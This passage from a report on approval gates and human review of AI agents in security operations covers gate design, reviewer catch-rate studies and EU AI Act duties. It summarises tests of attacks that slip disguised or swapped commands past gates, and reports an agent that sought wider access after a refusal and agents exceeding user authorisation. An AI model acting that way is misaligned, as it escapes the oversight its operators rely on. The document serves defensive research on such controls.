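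Surapani and colleagues would also record each agent's owner, permitted tools and approval thresholds, and review this record when the agent's tools change. Otherwise, an agent approved to read calendars may gain the ability to send email without anyone deciding that it should. They cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, and the identity company Strata, in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a responsible person across all their systems.

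### Binding and expiry

After the analyst approves an action, the gate ties the approval to the action's exact details. Jing's gate uses a digest, a short fingerprint of the data that changes if even one byte does. The software that runs the action computes the digest again and stops if it differs. An early version checked only the stated intent, so an attacker could get approval for a harmless file and then swap it for another. Jing tried seven such changes, and two deleted a decoy file. After the fix, none of the seven ran. Another version let attackers reuse old approvals and blocked only 77.8% of their attempts. Making each approval single-use raised this to 100%.

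A command that matches its approval can still be out of date. Suppose the analyst approves the suspension at 02:50, but the identity system is down and the agent tries again at 04:00. By then, the employee has called the help desk and proved who she is. *ZeroGate* (2026) describes a short-lived pass that permits one exact action once. Just before the action leaves the system, software rebuilds the final command, compares it with the pass and checks that the other conditions still hold. For a suspension, those conditions could include that the alert is still open and that nobody has verified the employee's identity since the approval. A pass for the suspension probably needs to last only a few minutes, but one for a firewall change planned for the weekend needs to last longer.

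### Running the action and checking the result

If the agent permanently holds the power to suspend accounts, an attacker who takes it over can ignore the gate. For high-impact actions, the Australian Signals Directorate recommends just-in-time credentials, which the system issues only when the agent needs them. Surapani and colleagues separate the identity an agent uses at start-up from its authority to take a particular action, which it receives only after the system has checked the request.

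In Microsoft's security products, for example, the permission for running hunting queries (searches for signs of attack) through the programming interface is ThreatHunting.Read.All, according to Microsoft documentation cited by De La Cruz and colleagues. That permission is read-only, so after the analyst approves the suspension, the gate would obtain a second credential to carry it out and let that credential expire within minutes.

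Many permission systems can't grant a permission as narrow as "suspend account 48213 once". Surapani and colleagues note that ordinary permissions in OAuth, a widespread standard for delegated access, may let an agent send email without specifying the recipient or the task. When the available permissions are too broad, the software that runs approved actions should hold the broad credential, keep it from the agent and enforce the narrower limit itself.

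A success message shows only that the identity system accepted the command, so the gate should then check that the right account is suspended and that its open sessions have ended. The gate should also save the account's settings before the suspension so that someone can restore them. Restoring access needs a separate check, because an intruder could phone the help desk and pretend to be the locked-out employee.

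### When nobody answers

An approval request may go unanswered because the night analyst is busy with another incident, or because it went to a mailbox that nobody reads any more. In Jing's design, an unanswered request counts as refused after a fixed time. If silence counted as consent, an attacker could win approvals by waiting for a public holiday or flooding the queue. The log attributes the refusal to no individual, because naming the analyst for a decision she never made would falsify the record.

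Refusing a request by default is safe when the agent asks to delete a file but less safe when it asks to lock out an intruder, so the team should decide in advance what happens while a request waits. The gate might page a second analyst after five minutes. After ten, it might apply a milder, pre-approved measure, such as ending the session and requiring further proof of identity. After fifteen, the request would expire and the agent would have to submit a new one with current evidence. If the expired request was to close an alert, the alert would stay open.

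If a team lets the suspension go ahead when nobody answers, it has in effect approved the suspension in advance, with a delay. The team should hold that arrangement to the same standards as actions that need no approval. Whatever the timeout, software should raise an alarm when requests go unanswered, or the team may not notice that its gate has stopped working.

### A test of separated duties

Jing's September 2026 paper gives the most detailed measurements of such a gate. In the paper's design, a planner drafts actions, a policy gate rules on them, an executor rechecks each approval and runs the action, and an auditor reviews the log on a schedule. The agent cannot write to the gate, its 17-rule policy or the log.

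The test set contains 313 cases: 54 ordinary tasks, 74 openly dangerous operations, 122 disguised ones, 31 attacks on the approval process and 32 deliberate faults, such as a missing policy file. Jing compared eight versions of the system, four of which appear below. The attack figures cover the 117 disguised operations that could run.

| Version | Disguised attacks that got through | Ordinary tasks refused |
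|---|---|---|
| No gate | 98.3% | 0% |
| Simple gate that matches text | 43.6% | 0% |
| Full gate with separated roles | 30.8% | 0% |
| Full gate and a sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

The last step comes from the sandbox, not from separated duties. The sandbox is an operating-system control that limits which files a program can access. Rechecking the file before it runs raised the share of post-approval attacks blocked from 61.3% to 90.3%, but had no effect on disguised attacks. A team that left out either control would be open to attacks that the other doesn't stop.

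The sandbox also blocked six of the 54 ordinary tasks because its list of permitted folders differed from the gate's. The gate itself refused none. Better configuration might allow some of these tasks. With so few tasks tested, the true share of ordinary tasks blocked could be anywhere from about 5% to 22%.

The software added little delay, only 4–6 milliseconds with an empty log, Jing reports. Finding a fresh approval among 50,000 log entries took 164 milliseconds, which a better search method cut to under one millisecond. Waiting for a human reviewer would take far longer, but no reviewers took part. The headline results assume that every request for approval succeeds, as if the agent approved its own requests, so an attentive reviewer could only lower the 7.7% figure. When Jing deliberately broke parts of the system, it refused to act in 87.5% of cases.

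The paper is a preprint by one independent researcher, who tested commands on a single Windows machine, not account suspensions across a company. The 7.7% also depends on a simulation of the sandbox. In tests on the real sandbox, 5 of 66 usable attacks (7.6%) took effect, but they were not the five the simulation had predicted. One of the attacks that took effect deleted a decoy file on another drive, outside the area where the agent was supposed to work.

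### Three ways to review an action

A person can approve each action, approve a class of actions in advance, or have another model review actions first. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has elements of all three. Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes a Manual mode, in which the agent asks the user before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In auto mode, a second model called a classifier reviews actions instead. Interactive terminal sessions have started in auto mode by default since version 2.1.283.

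Anthropic says that fixed rules to deny an action or ask the user apply before the classifier sees the action. A company can list the code repositories, storage and domains it trusts so that the classifier stops blocking routine work there. According to the March documentation, quoted in *Auto mode for Claude Code* (Willison, 2026), the classifier blocks actions that exceed the task, target unfamiliar systems or seem to follow hostile instructions. An unofficial May 2026 guide from Arantic says that the agent goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

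Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, explains that frequent permission requests kept people from leaving long tasks to run, and that some developers turned off permission checks. It claims that auto mode is less risky than skipping the checks, which is a weaker claim than saying it matches a careful reviewer. Anthropic also reports that users accept 93% of manual prompts, which could mean that the agent is usually right or that users have stopped reading the prompts.

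| Method | What happens to the 02:40 suspension | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves each action | It waits for the night analyst | The analyst can consider facts that no rule anticipated | Delay, and approval out of habit |
| A person approves a class in advance | It runs at once if it fits the limits | The team decides without time pressure | Nobody examines this particular case |
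| A second model reviews and escalates some | It runs, stops or goes to the analyst within seconds | The model may notice a disguised action that fixed rules miss | The model may share the agent's mistakes or be talked round |

Advance approval needs tight limits, like those in Zeltser's sample row for isolating computers. Surapani and colleagues consider it a weak control to approve a whole tool before work begins, because nobody yet knows how the agent will use it. Even within tight limits, permitted actions can be harmful in combination, such as reading a sensitive file and then sending an email.

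For security work, a second model is safest when it can block an action or refer it to a person, but can't waive an approval that the policy requires. Letting the model approve actions in the user's place is easier to justify for code edits that a developer can undo than for suspending an administrator's account during an attack.

### Refusing, pausing and stopping

An agent keeps running after one of its actions is refused. If the analyst rejects the suspension, the agent may propose resetting the employee's password, which would also lock her out. In one of Jing's tests, an agent tried on its own initiative to get wider access after a refusal, and failed only because no approval channel existed. A gate can guard against this by pausing an agent that keeps trying to achieve the same effect in other ways.

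Pausing an agent blocks new actions but keeps its work, so an analyst can inspect the work and let the agent continue. Commands already sent may still take effect. Approvals granted before the pause should expire, or at least be rechecked when the agent resumes.

Stopping an agent ends its task, and someone has to withdraw its credentials, cancel its waiting requests and stop any other agents it has started. The stop control has to work without the agent's cooperation, so typing "stop" into the chat is not enough. Surapani and colleagues consider revoking credentials an unsolved problem, because a credential can remain valid after the task that justified it has changed or ended. They also distinguish suspending an agent's identity from retiring it, and keep the records in both cases.

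None of these controls reverses what the agent has already done. If the analyst stops it at 03:00, the employee's account is still suspended and her laptop is still offline. Someone has to list the completed actions and undo each one, using an account that the agent could not have locked. The Australian Signals Directorate also recommends being able to return an agent to an earlier version that behaved well, which may prevent the next mistake but does not restore the employee's access.

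## How well human reviewers catch the AI's mistakes

An approval gate guarantees that an authorised person approved the action, but that person may not have noticed a mistake. If the night analyst approves the 02:40 suspension without asking whether the employee might be travelling, the gate has worked as designed and an innocent employee still loses access to her account. The cost test assumed that reviewers catch 60% of wrong actions. Few studies have measured the catch rate, and one large experiment found a rate far below 60%.

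### Automation bias, approval fatigue and loss of skill

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking. Researchers knew it from aviation and task monitoring long before language models. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), people working with older automated systems both overlooked problems that the system failed to flag (errors of omission) and acted on its wrong advice (errors of commission). At 02:40, an analyst commits an error of omission if the assistant wrongly closes the alert as ordinary travel and she never looks at it. She commits an error of commission if she suspends the traveller because the screen wrongly shows "compromised".

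*Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on how far language models defer to code-scanning software, summarises older research on people's trust in machines. People can trust a machine too much, but they can also trust it too little, often because it has raised too many false alarms. In medicine, a systematic review of software that advises clinicians found that users made errors by following wrong advice. The way the software presented its advice and the effort users put into verifying it both affected these errors.

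Approval fatigue comes instead from the number of requests. Even an analyst who distrusts the assistant can approve the sixtieth request of the night without checking it. SOCs had a version of this problem before they had AI assistants. Ndichu and colleagues report that analysts who face a steady stream of worthless alerts write blanket suppression rules, skim by severity and rely on the severity score that a tool assigns. They propose measuring the decline in an analyst's accuracy as Q(0) − Q(t), where Q(t) is accuracy t hours into a shift. An analyst who is right 90% of the time at the start and 75% after eight hours has lost 15 percentage points. Much of the evidence for this decline comes from analysts' own impressions.

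Skills fade over months or years. An analyst who has not traced a suspicious sign-in by hand for a year may no longer know what is missing from the assistant's version, and may not notice that she has lost the skill. *Trusting the Tool* cites research on office work with language models in which fluent assistance left people feeling that they understood a great deal, even though they learned the least.

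Automation bias, fatigue and loss of skill have different signs, so a team can check which problem it has. Analysts with automation bias make worse decisions when they can see a wrong AI answer than when they can't. Tired analysts should do worse at the end of a shift than at the start, and analysts who are losing skill should do worse without the AI this year than they did last year.

### What practitioners fear

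Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 SOC practitioners from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. In almost every interview, over-reliance received the highest risk rating, above invented output and leaked data, mainly because it could let a real attack through. The head of security at one large company said, "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks." A SOC manager said over-reliance develops when the tool works well for a while and people skip one review, then another, until the model is making decisions that nobody noticed handing over to it.

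The participants' explanations cover all three mechanisms: persuasive but wrong reasoning, time pressure and exhaustion, and the gradual loss of the ability to check independently through constant use. They also mentioned a fourth factor, that analysts feel less personally accountable when an AI shares the decision.

These are opinions, and the interviewers probably made over-reliance more prominent by including it in a list of five risks for participants to rate. Most participants said people should verify a model's output before it takes effect. A few admitted they don't always do so, and how often the others skip it can't be determined from interviews.

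A majority also wanted assistants to err on the side of false alarms and leave the final check to people. This makes sense for any single case, since a missed attack usually does more harm than an unnecessary investigation. But over a whole shift, the extra alarms give reviewers more requests to check, and false alarms are a known reason people start ignoring a tool.

### What analysts did with the AI's drafts

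*A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which two doctoral researchers spent six months in a multinational company's security operations center. They worked with 18 participants to build LLM tools for writing log searches, finding the root cause of incidents and tracking down computers that had stopped reporting. Analysts treated the output as provisional. They wanted to be able to inspect a result quickly, get consistent answers to similar questions, and spend less time checking than the tool saved. They complained when an early version of the search tool filled fields with generic or invented values, and the researchers changed it. The study did not measure how many errors the analysts missed, and the researchers were observing tools they had built.

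The most detailed record comes from a university. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes the Companion, an agent with read-only access that looks up evidence for an alert and drafts the closing report. Six experienced analysts used it voluntarily on 108 tickets between late April and the end of July 2026, and three of them handled 100 of those tickets. The researchers compared each draft with the report the analyst filed.

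| What the analyst did | Tickets (of 108) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Used all or part of the draft's text | 98 | 91% |
| Filed the same verdict as the Companion | 72 | 67% |
| Kept the Companion's recommendation | 74 | 69% |
| Deleted the recommended action | 34 | 31% |

Analysts judged the recommendation separately from the evidence, since they reused nearly as much of the draft when they deleted a recommended action as when they kept it. They often knew something the Companion could not look up. Fifteen of the alerts that it marked uncertain and analysts closed as benign came from one rule about a tunnelling service, which is ordinary on a campus where students run their own devices. In two of the 34 cases, someone had already taken the recommended action.

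The analysts also caught outright errors. In one ticket, the Companion named a suspicious web address that appeared neither in the alert nor in any search result. Nothing in the draft distinguished it from a real finding, and the analyst discovered it was made up only by asking where it had come from.

All but two of the verdicts that analysts changed became less alarming. The paper's counts imply that analysts accepted all 38 of the Companion's benign verdicts. Real attacks are rare, so all 38 alerts may have been harmless. But practitioners most fear that the AI will dismiss a real attack, and the study contains no example of an analyst catching that error. Banstola and colleagues did not have independent analysts redo the tickets, so the number of missed errors is unknown. Their analysts also had unusual reasons to be careful, because the Companion had no official standing and they used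 it at their own risk. The researchers wonder whether that caution would last if management formally approved the tool.

The earlier study of 3,090 queries to GPT-4 has the same gap, because its logs record what the analysts asked but not whether they acted on wrong answers.

### What experiments measured

Kramer and colleagues tested a model's incident summaries with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents. Banstola and colleagues and Hahn and colleagues both cite the study. The summaries the model wrote alone often had gaps and factual errors. When analysts worked with the model, they spent less effort, and the summaries could become more readable and consistent. But a readable summary can still lack important details, and its polish may make the gaps harder to notice.

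Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment that directly measured catch rates in coding. In a test environment, 1,053 paid professional testers worked with the company's coding agent and approved or refused its requests to run commands. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. They refused the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

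The automated check in the agent's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. People stopped six of the 116 commands that the check let through, so adding human review to it would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The 13.6% figure may not apply to a SOC. The testers had no stake in the systems they were protecting, and many were probably trying to finish a paid task. Anthropic compared them with an automated check that it was promoting. It also doesn't state whether it randomized the position of the dangerous command, so some of the decline may come from differences between people with short sessions and people with long ones.

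How well reviewers catch an AI's mistakes seems to depend a good deal on their expertise and their stake in the outcome. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine recruited online crowd workers for tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no bias had experts doing tasks from their own field, and three other studies with such experts found much weaker evidence of bias. Thirteen studies are too few to be conclusive, but they suggest that laboratory results exaggerate the problem for analysts working on their own cases.

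Other experiments have looked at who follows wrong advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people from the US Military Academy at West Point with members of the general public on an identification task. In easy cases where the AI was wrong, the West Point group's odds of following it were about 60% lower, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and other factors. Beliefs about AI made no detectable difference. But in a randomised experiment with 2,784 people, described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, participants with favourable views of AI corrected fewer of its mistakes. Participants in that experiment also corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra effort.

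### A day with 1,000 recommendations

If an assistant makes 1,000 recommendations a day and 20 are wrong, reviewers who catch 60% of errors will stop 12 and approve 8. At 30 seconds each, the 1,000 reviews take 8.3 hours, a full shift for one analyst with no breaks.

The team could instead review only the riskiest tenth. In this example, those 100 recommendations contain half of the errors, and each of those errors costs the company 10,000 if it gets through. Each of the other ten errors costs 200. All figures are illustrative.

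| | Review all, catch rate 60% | Review all, catch rate 20% | Riskiest tenth, 30 seconds each, catch rate 60% | Riskiest tenth, 3 minutes each, catch rate 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing time | 8.3 hours | 8.3 hours | 50 minutes | 5 hours |
| Wrong recommendations stopped | 12 | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| Wrong recommendations passed | 8 | 16 | 14 | 11 |
| Cost of those passed | 40,800 | 81,600 | 42,000 | 12,000 |

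If the catch rate stays at 60%, reviewing only the riskiest tenth stops six errors, compared with 12 under full review. Even perfect reviewers would stop only ten, because that tenth contains only ten errors. The additional errors that get through do little damage, so the total damage hardly changes, and the team saves about seven and a half hours. If the team spends part of that time on longer reviews and this raises the catch rate to 90%, the damage falls by about 70%.

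The catch rate is also unlikely to stay at 60% for someone who reads 1,000 requests at 30 seconds each. If it falls below 30%, full review stops fewer errors than reviewing only the tenth at 60%. If reviewers did no better than Anthropic's testers, full review would stop about three errors a day.

Reviewers also reject correct recommendations. If they wrongly reject 2% of the 980 correct ones, they block about 20 correct actions a day to stop 12 wrong ones. If they reviewed only the riskiest tenth of recommendations and made errors at the same rate, they would block about two correct actions a day.

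This depends on correctly identifying the riskiest tenth of cases. If the team ranks cases by the assistant's own confidence, an attack that the assistant confidently mistakes for a business trip will rank among the safest. It is safer to rank them by the potential harm of the action and the importance of the account or machine. Checking a random 45 of the other 900 cases takes about 23 minutes and stops an error only about once every three days, but it is still worthwhile, mainly because it shows whether the unreviewed cases are as safe as the team assumes.

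### Is human approval a rubber stamp?

Many critics of human approval cite how often people approve requests. Resilient Cyber's practitioner newsletter *the human in the loop illusion* treated the 93% acceptance rate for Anthropic's permission requests as an admission that the human in the loop does not work as designed. Anthropic has since put the figure at 97%.

The objection is stronger without the approval rate. People miss most dangerous requests even when the danger is obvious, they miss more as requests accumulate, and they add almost nothing to a decent automated check. Requiring their approval also delays containment and puts a person's name on a decision that the person never really made. A company that trusts its human approval step may be worse off than one that knows it has none, because it will not look for other protection.

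The approval rate is weak evidence because, when errors are rare, it barely distinguishes a careful reviewer from one who approves everything. In the example with 1,000 recommendations, a perfect reviewer approves 98.0% of requests, a reviewer with a 60% catch rate approves 98.8%, and one who approves everything approves 100%. Anthropic concedes that most of its requests probably concern safe, routine commands. Its experiment is much better evidence, and it supports the objection in cases where people approve a long run of short technical requests.

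Other kinds of review work better. The same coding agent sometimes presents a whole plan for approval, and users reject 39% of those plans. Some of the rejections must reflect taste, so 39% isn't the rate at which users catch mistakes, but it does show that they are willing to refuse. The university analysts deleted the proposed action on almost a third of their tickets. Their median time from loading a ticket into the Companion to closing it was 11.5 minutes, including interruptions, which allows much more checking than 30 seconds does.

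People can also contribute facts that no check of the command itself would reveal. One manager told Thurner and colleagues that a language model kept flagging the company's nightly backups as data theft, because large encrypted transfers at night fit the pattern. A reviewer who knows about the backups, or about a payment run scheduled for that night, can stop a mistake that looks correct on the evidence available to the AI. But an analyst at an outside monitoring company may know no more about the payment run than the assistant does.

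Automated review also makes mistakes. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an early version of Anthropic's automated check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. Anthropic describes switching to the automated check as "arguably a regression" for someone who inspects every action carefully, and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

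So the objection rules out human approval as a bulk filter, but not as a deliberate decision about a few serious actions. How well SOC analysts make those decisions is still unmeasured, because none of the field studies counted how many wrong containment proposals the analysts stopped. In the cost test, asking before shutting down the identity server was worthwhile only if reviewers caught at least 38% of wrong shutdowns, nearly three times the rate of Anthropic's testers. A team can measure its own rate instead of assuming it, by using seeded test cases with known answers.

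### Judging before seeing the answer

Making people decide before they see the AI's recommendation can counter automation bias. Psychologists call this a cognitive forcing function, and *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that it reduces over-reliance. At 02:40, the screen would first show the sign-in, the new device and the empty calendar. The analyst would choose to suspend the account, leave it alone or ask for more evidence, and only then see what the assistant proposed. If her choice differed from the assistant's proposal, she would have to look at the case again.

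Requiring analysts to enter their own answer before they see the AI's takes longer than letting them read a recommendation and agree with it, so it suits the riskiest tenth of cases better than the whole queue. It is also easy to defeat, because an analyst in a hurry can enter any answer just to see the AI's, and a headline such as "Compromised account: suspend?" reveals the AI's answer before she starts.

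A team can test whether hiding the AI's answer helps its own analysts by adapting the design in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025). That trial randomly assigned 167 outside security analysts to three groups, each of which sorted 25 reported emails. The first group got the emails in an order ranked by the AI agent, along with its verdicts, brief reasons and information about its accuracy. The second got the same order but saw nothing about an AI, and a control group got the emails in random order. Comparing the first two groups isolates the effect of reading the AI's answer. Experts had already established which emails were malicious, so the trial could score accuracy as well as agreement.

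That product normally closes the emails it judges harmless without an analyst seeing them. In the trial, the group that saw the AI's verdicts had to sort those emails too. Any test of reviewers needs to include emails the AI judged harmless, because otherwise it would leave out the attacks that the AI wrongly dismissed.

### Raw evidence and explanations

According to *Trusting the Tool*, an AI's explanations can increase over-reliance on it, but they reduce over-reliance when checking its answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. Many of the practitioners whom Thurner and colleagues interviewed wanted the assistant to give its reasoning and sources, though one warned that an explanation can make a wrong answer persuasive.

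Explanation tools have a discouraging record in SOCs. Hahn and colleagues cite a study by Nyre-Yu and colleagues of an explainable-AI tool that a security team deployed. Analysts made little use of it, and it did not improve their accuracy. A single deployment doesn't prove that explanations are useless, but it is a reason to test an explanation tool before relying on it. Hahn and colleagues also cite work by Rastogi and co-authors in which generic explanation techniques often failed analysts, who had many alerts and little time and needed something short that they could act on.

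Raw evidence has done better, at least in winning analysts' acceptance. The Companion at first reported its search results as text, and analysts used it on only three tickets in more than four weeks. One analyst insisted on repeating every search by hand. The researchers then made it attach screenshots of the pages it had consulted. Use rose sharply, and analysts kept at least some of the screenshots in 90% of later reports. The software captured the images directly from each source, so the text-only model could not have made them up.

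A genuine screenshot can still support a false conclusion. One alert included a reference link to a known piece of malware as background. The Companion looked the malware up and reported it as if it were on the computer in question. A screenshot of that search would have been genuine, but it would not have shown that the malware was on the computer. In the 02:40 case, the analyst therefore needs to see the log entry that places the unfamiliar program on this employee's laptop, not just evidence that the program exists.

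### Fewer requests

Sending reviewers fewer requests would reduce their fatigue, and the fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment suggests that this would help. It would not be enough by itself, because testers near the start of a session, who had hardly had time to tire, still approved about five out of six dangerous commands.

If a team doesn't reduce the number of approval requests, its staff will find ways to do so themselves. Anthropic found that by June 2026 nearly half of active command-line users had written rules that let shell commands run without approval, and almost all of these users had rules broad enough to allow practically anything. SOC analysts write blanket suppression rules against useless alerts for the same reason. It is better for a team to decide openly which requests to drop than to learn after an incident which ones an exhausted analyst had switched off.

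The remaining requests should be as easy to refuse as to approve. If approval takes one click and refusal requires a written justification, the extra work encourages analysts to approve. This fits the experiment with 2,784 people, in which extra effort discouraged corrections.

### Training, rotation and practice

Participants in the interview study proposed regular awareness training. People sometimes cite the West Point result as evidence for training, but it compares different groups of people, so it can't separate the effect of the academy's teaching from differences in who chose to attend. Training that includes wrong AI recommendations, followed by feedback on which ones the analyst missed, seems more promising than a lecture on automation bias. None of these studies tested either kind of training in a SOC.

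They didn't test rotation either. Moving an analyst off the approval queue after a set number of requests should limit fatigue, and the coding experiment gives some reason to set that number well below 50. Rotation doesn't reduce automation bias, because the next analyst sees the same persuasive recommendation.

Rotation may be more useful for preserving skill, if it regularly gives every analyst cases to investigate without the assistant. The evidence that SOC analysts are losing skill is still anecdotal, but there are signs of dependence. Towards the end of the university study, one of the heaviest users said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." In the company that Hahn and colleagues studied, a new recruit started investigations by using the root-cause tool to learn how to approach them, and thought it could train other newcomers. The tool might teach newcomers to investigate,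 or they might never learn to start an investigation without it.

The university SOC guarded against missed errors by giving the Companion only to analysts its managers considered experienced, all with at least six months in the job. Some practitioners whom Thurner and colleagues interviewed also thought only experts can reliably spot a model's mistakes. Relying on experienced analysts makes sense today, but if assistants take over the routine tickets on which junior analysts learn, a SOC will have to reserve some of those tickets for junior analysts so that they can become experts, even though the assistant could close them faster.

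## Which decisions the law covers, and which need a record of AI involvement

No general law requires every company to have a person approve the 02:40 suspension or to record that an AI proposed it, but several laws cover parts of that decision. The EU's AI Act sets rules on logging and human oversight only for systems it classes as high-risk, which probably excludes most alert triage. Data protection law applies once an automated decision affects someone seriously enough. Security laws require records of events such as incidents and access changes, whether a person or a machine acted.

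### The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems

The AI Act divides its duties between the provider, which develops an AI system or brings it to market under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. In the 02:40 case, the assistant's vendor is the provider and the employee's company is the deployer. Vendors outside the EU also have duties if people use their systems' output in the EU. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI regulation. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an unofficial marked-up copy by the law firm Osborne Clarke, gives the combined text.

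Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be designed so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people spot situations in which the system becomes risky, let the provider follow its performance after sale, and let the deployer monitor it in use. The article specifies what the logs must contain only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. Those logs must include the names of the people who verified a match. A security assistant's log could therefore satisfy Article 12 without naming the analyst who approved the suspension.

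Article 14 requires that a system be designed so people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, remain aware of automation bias, override or reverse what it does, and stop it. Oversight measures should match the system's risk, autonomy and context. The article does not require a person to approve every action, so a human on the loop may be enough if that person can intervene in time. *Human oversight for high-risk AI systems* (2026), from the German electrical engineering association VDE, adds that providers must build in constraints the system cannot override. An approval gate is one such constraint.

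Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A night analyst who may approve suspensions but not refuse them would lack the necessary authority. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

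The provider, under Article 19, and the deployer, under Article 26, must each keep the automatic logs they control. They must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep these logs with the records that financial law already requires. If the assistant runs in the vendor's cloud, the vendor may hold most of the logs, so a company that wants to reconstruct its own decisions should secure access to them by contract.

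### When the duties start

These duties do not apply yet. They start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I, such as lifts and medical devices. The Annex III duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* attributes the delay to late technical standards and to member states that were slow to set up their supervisory authorities.

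Systems already in use may be exempt for longer. Under Article 111, a high-risk system that reaches the market before the starting date comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly. If one unit was lawfully sold before that date, later units of the same type and model are also exempt as long as the design stays the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

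Security assistants may not benefit from this for long. Vendors often replace the underlying model, and an update that lets an assistant act where it used to advise could well count as a significant change. A company that buys an insider-risk tool in November 2027 may still have to comply later.

### Test one: alert triage at a power company

If the employee works for an electricity supplier, an assistant that protects the company's network might at first seem to fall under Annex III, which covers AI systems intended as safety components in the supply of electricity.

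Recital 55 of the Act, however, says that components intended solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components. A recital isn't binding by itself, but courts use it to interpret the articles. The European Commission has since taken the same position in draft guidelines. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, these distinguish a "safety component" from a "cybersecurity component". The law firm Cuatrecasas reports that under the guidelines a safety component must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure. An assistant that investigates sign-ins to office accounts doesn't do that, so this entry very probably doesn't cover it, and Articles 12, 14, 19 and 26 don't apply to it on this ground.

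The word "solely" matters, however, because an agent that also handles overheating alarms from transformers is no longer used only for cybersecurity. It is harder to classify an agent that deals only with cyberattacks but can isolate the computers operators use to balance the grid, since a mistaken isolation during a storm could endanger people. The Act's definition of a safety component includes a component whose failure endangers health and safety, and the July amendments added a paragraph to Article 6 that reinforces this.

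A vendor could answer that a faulty firewall can also cut off a control room, and that recital 55 would exclude almost nothing if every such danger brought a security product back into the Act. That reading is reasonable, but the recital has less legal authority than the article, and the Commission published its draft before the EU adopted the amendments. The power company can avoid the dispute by giving the agent no commands that reach the control network. This restriction also makes sense under the cost test, because a wrong action there could do enormous harm.

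The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) may change. The Act required guidelines by 2 February 2026, but the Commission published the draft on 19 May and took comments until 23 June. The draft states that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Mondaq's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) predicts that the final version will appear before the high-risk duties begin and that national authorities will still use it as a benchmark.

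### Test two: scoring employees for insider risk

An insider-risk tool looks for staff who may steal data or sabotage systems. Suppose such a tool gives every employee a daily score from 0 to 100, based on downloads, working hours and failed attempts to open restricted files, and reports anyone who scores above 80 to the security team.

Annex III also covers AI systems intended to "monitor and evaluate the performance and behaviour" of people in work relationships. The tool monitors and evaluates employees' behaviour, so it seems to be covered. The cybersecurity exclusion in Recital 55 does not apply, because it concerns critical infrastructure and the employment entry has no similar exclusion.

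The vendor's best argument is that the product is intended to protect data and that nobody uses it to judge how well people do their jobs. Intended purpose carries a lot of weight under the draft guidelines, but the Act defines it by the vendor's instructions, technical documents and sales material together. Advertising the product in a brochure as a way to spot disgruntled staff before they resign would undermine the argument. Cuatrecasas also describes the Commission's approach to the employment entry as broad and functional.

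Article 6 exempts some Annex III systems from the high-risk class if they don't pose a significant risk, for instance because they do only a narrow procedural task. Systems that profile people never qualify for this exemption. EU data protection law defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, including behaviour and reliability, and a daily risk score is a clear example.

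Requiring a human to review each flagged employee doesn't change the classification either. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* reports that the draft guidelines treat human involvement as a condition of compliance, not an exemption. The guidelines also treat linked agents as one system when they serve a high-risk purpose together. A company can't avoid the Act by having one agent calculate the score, another open the case and a third suspend the account.

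The tool is therefore probably high-risk, and a company that plans to use it after December 2027 should prepare for that. Before using it at work, the employer will have to inform the affected workers and their representatives. The employer will also have to tell people that a high-risk system makes or assists decisions about them. Those duties concern the use of the system, so they don't seem to require the security team to tell a suspect that it has opened a case.

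A company can take on the provider's heavier duties by accident. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026), this can happen when an organisation builds an agent for a high-risk purpose or uses a general-purpose tool for one. A security manager may be doing this by connecting a chatbot to the access logs and having it rank staff by how likely they are to leak documents. The company could then need a risk-management system, technical documentation and a conformity assessment.

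The 02:40 assistant falls between the two tests. Comparing one sign-in with the employee's history is a judgement about an event, but many security products also keep a running risk score for each user, which is much closer to what the insider-risk tool does. A product could fall outside the infrastructure entry and still come under the employment entry because of that one feature. Buyers should ask which features score people and whether they can switch those features off.

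### The draft European standards

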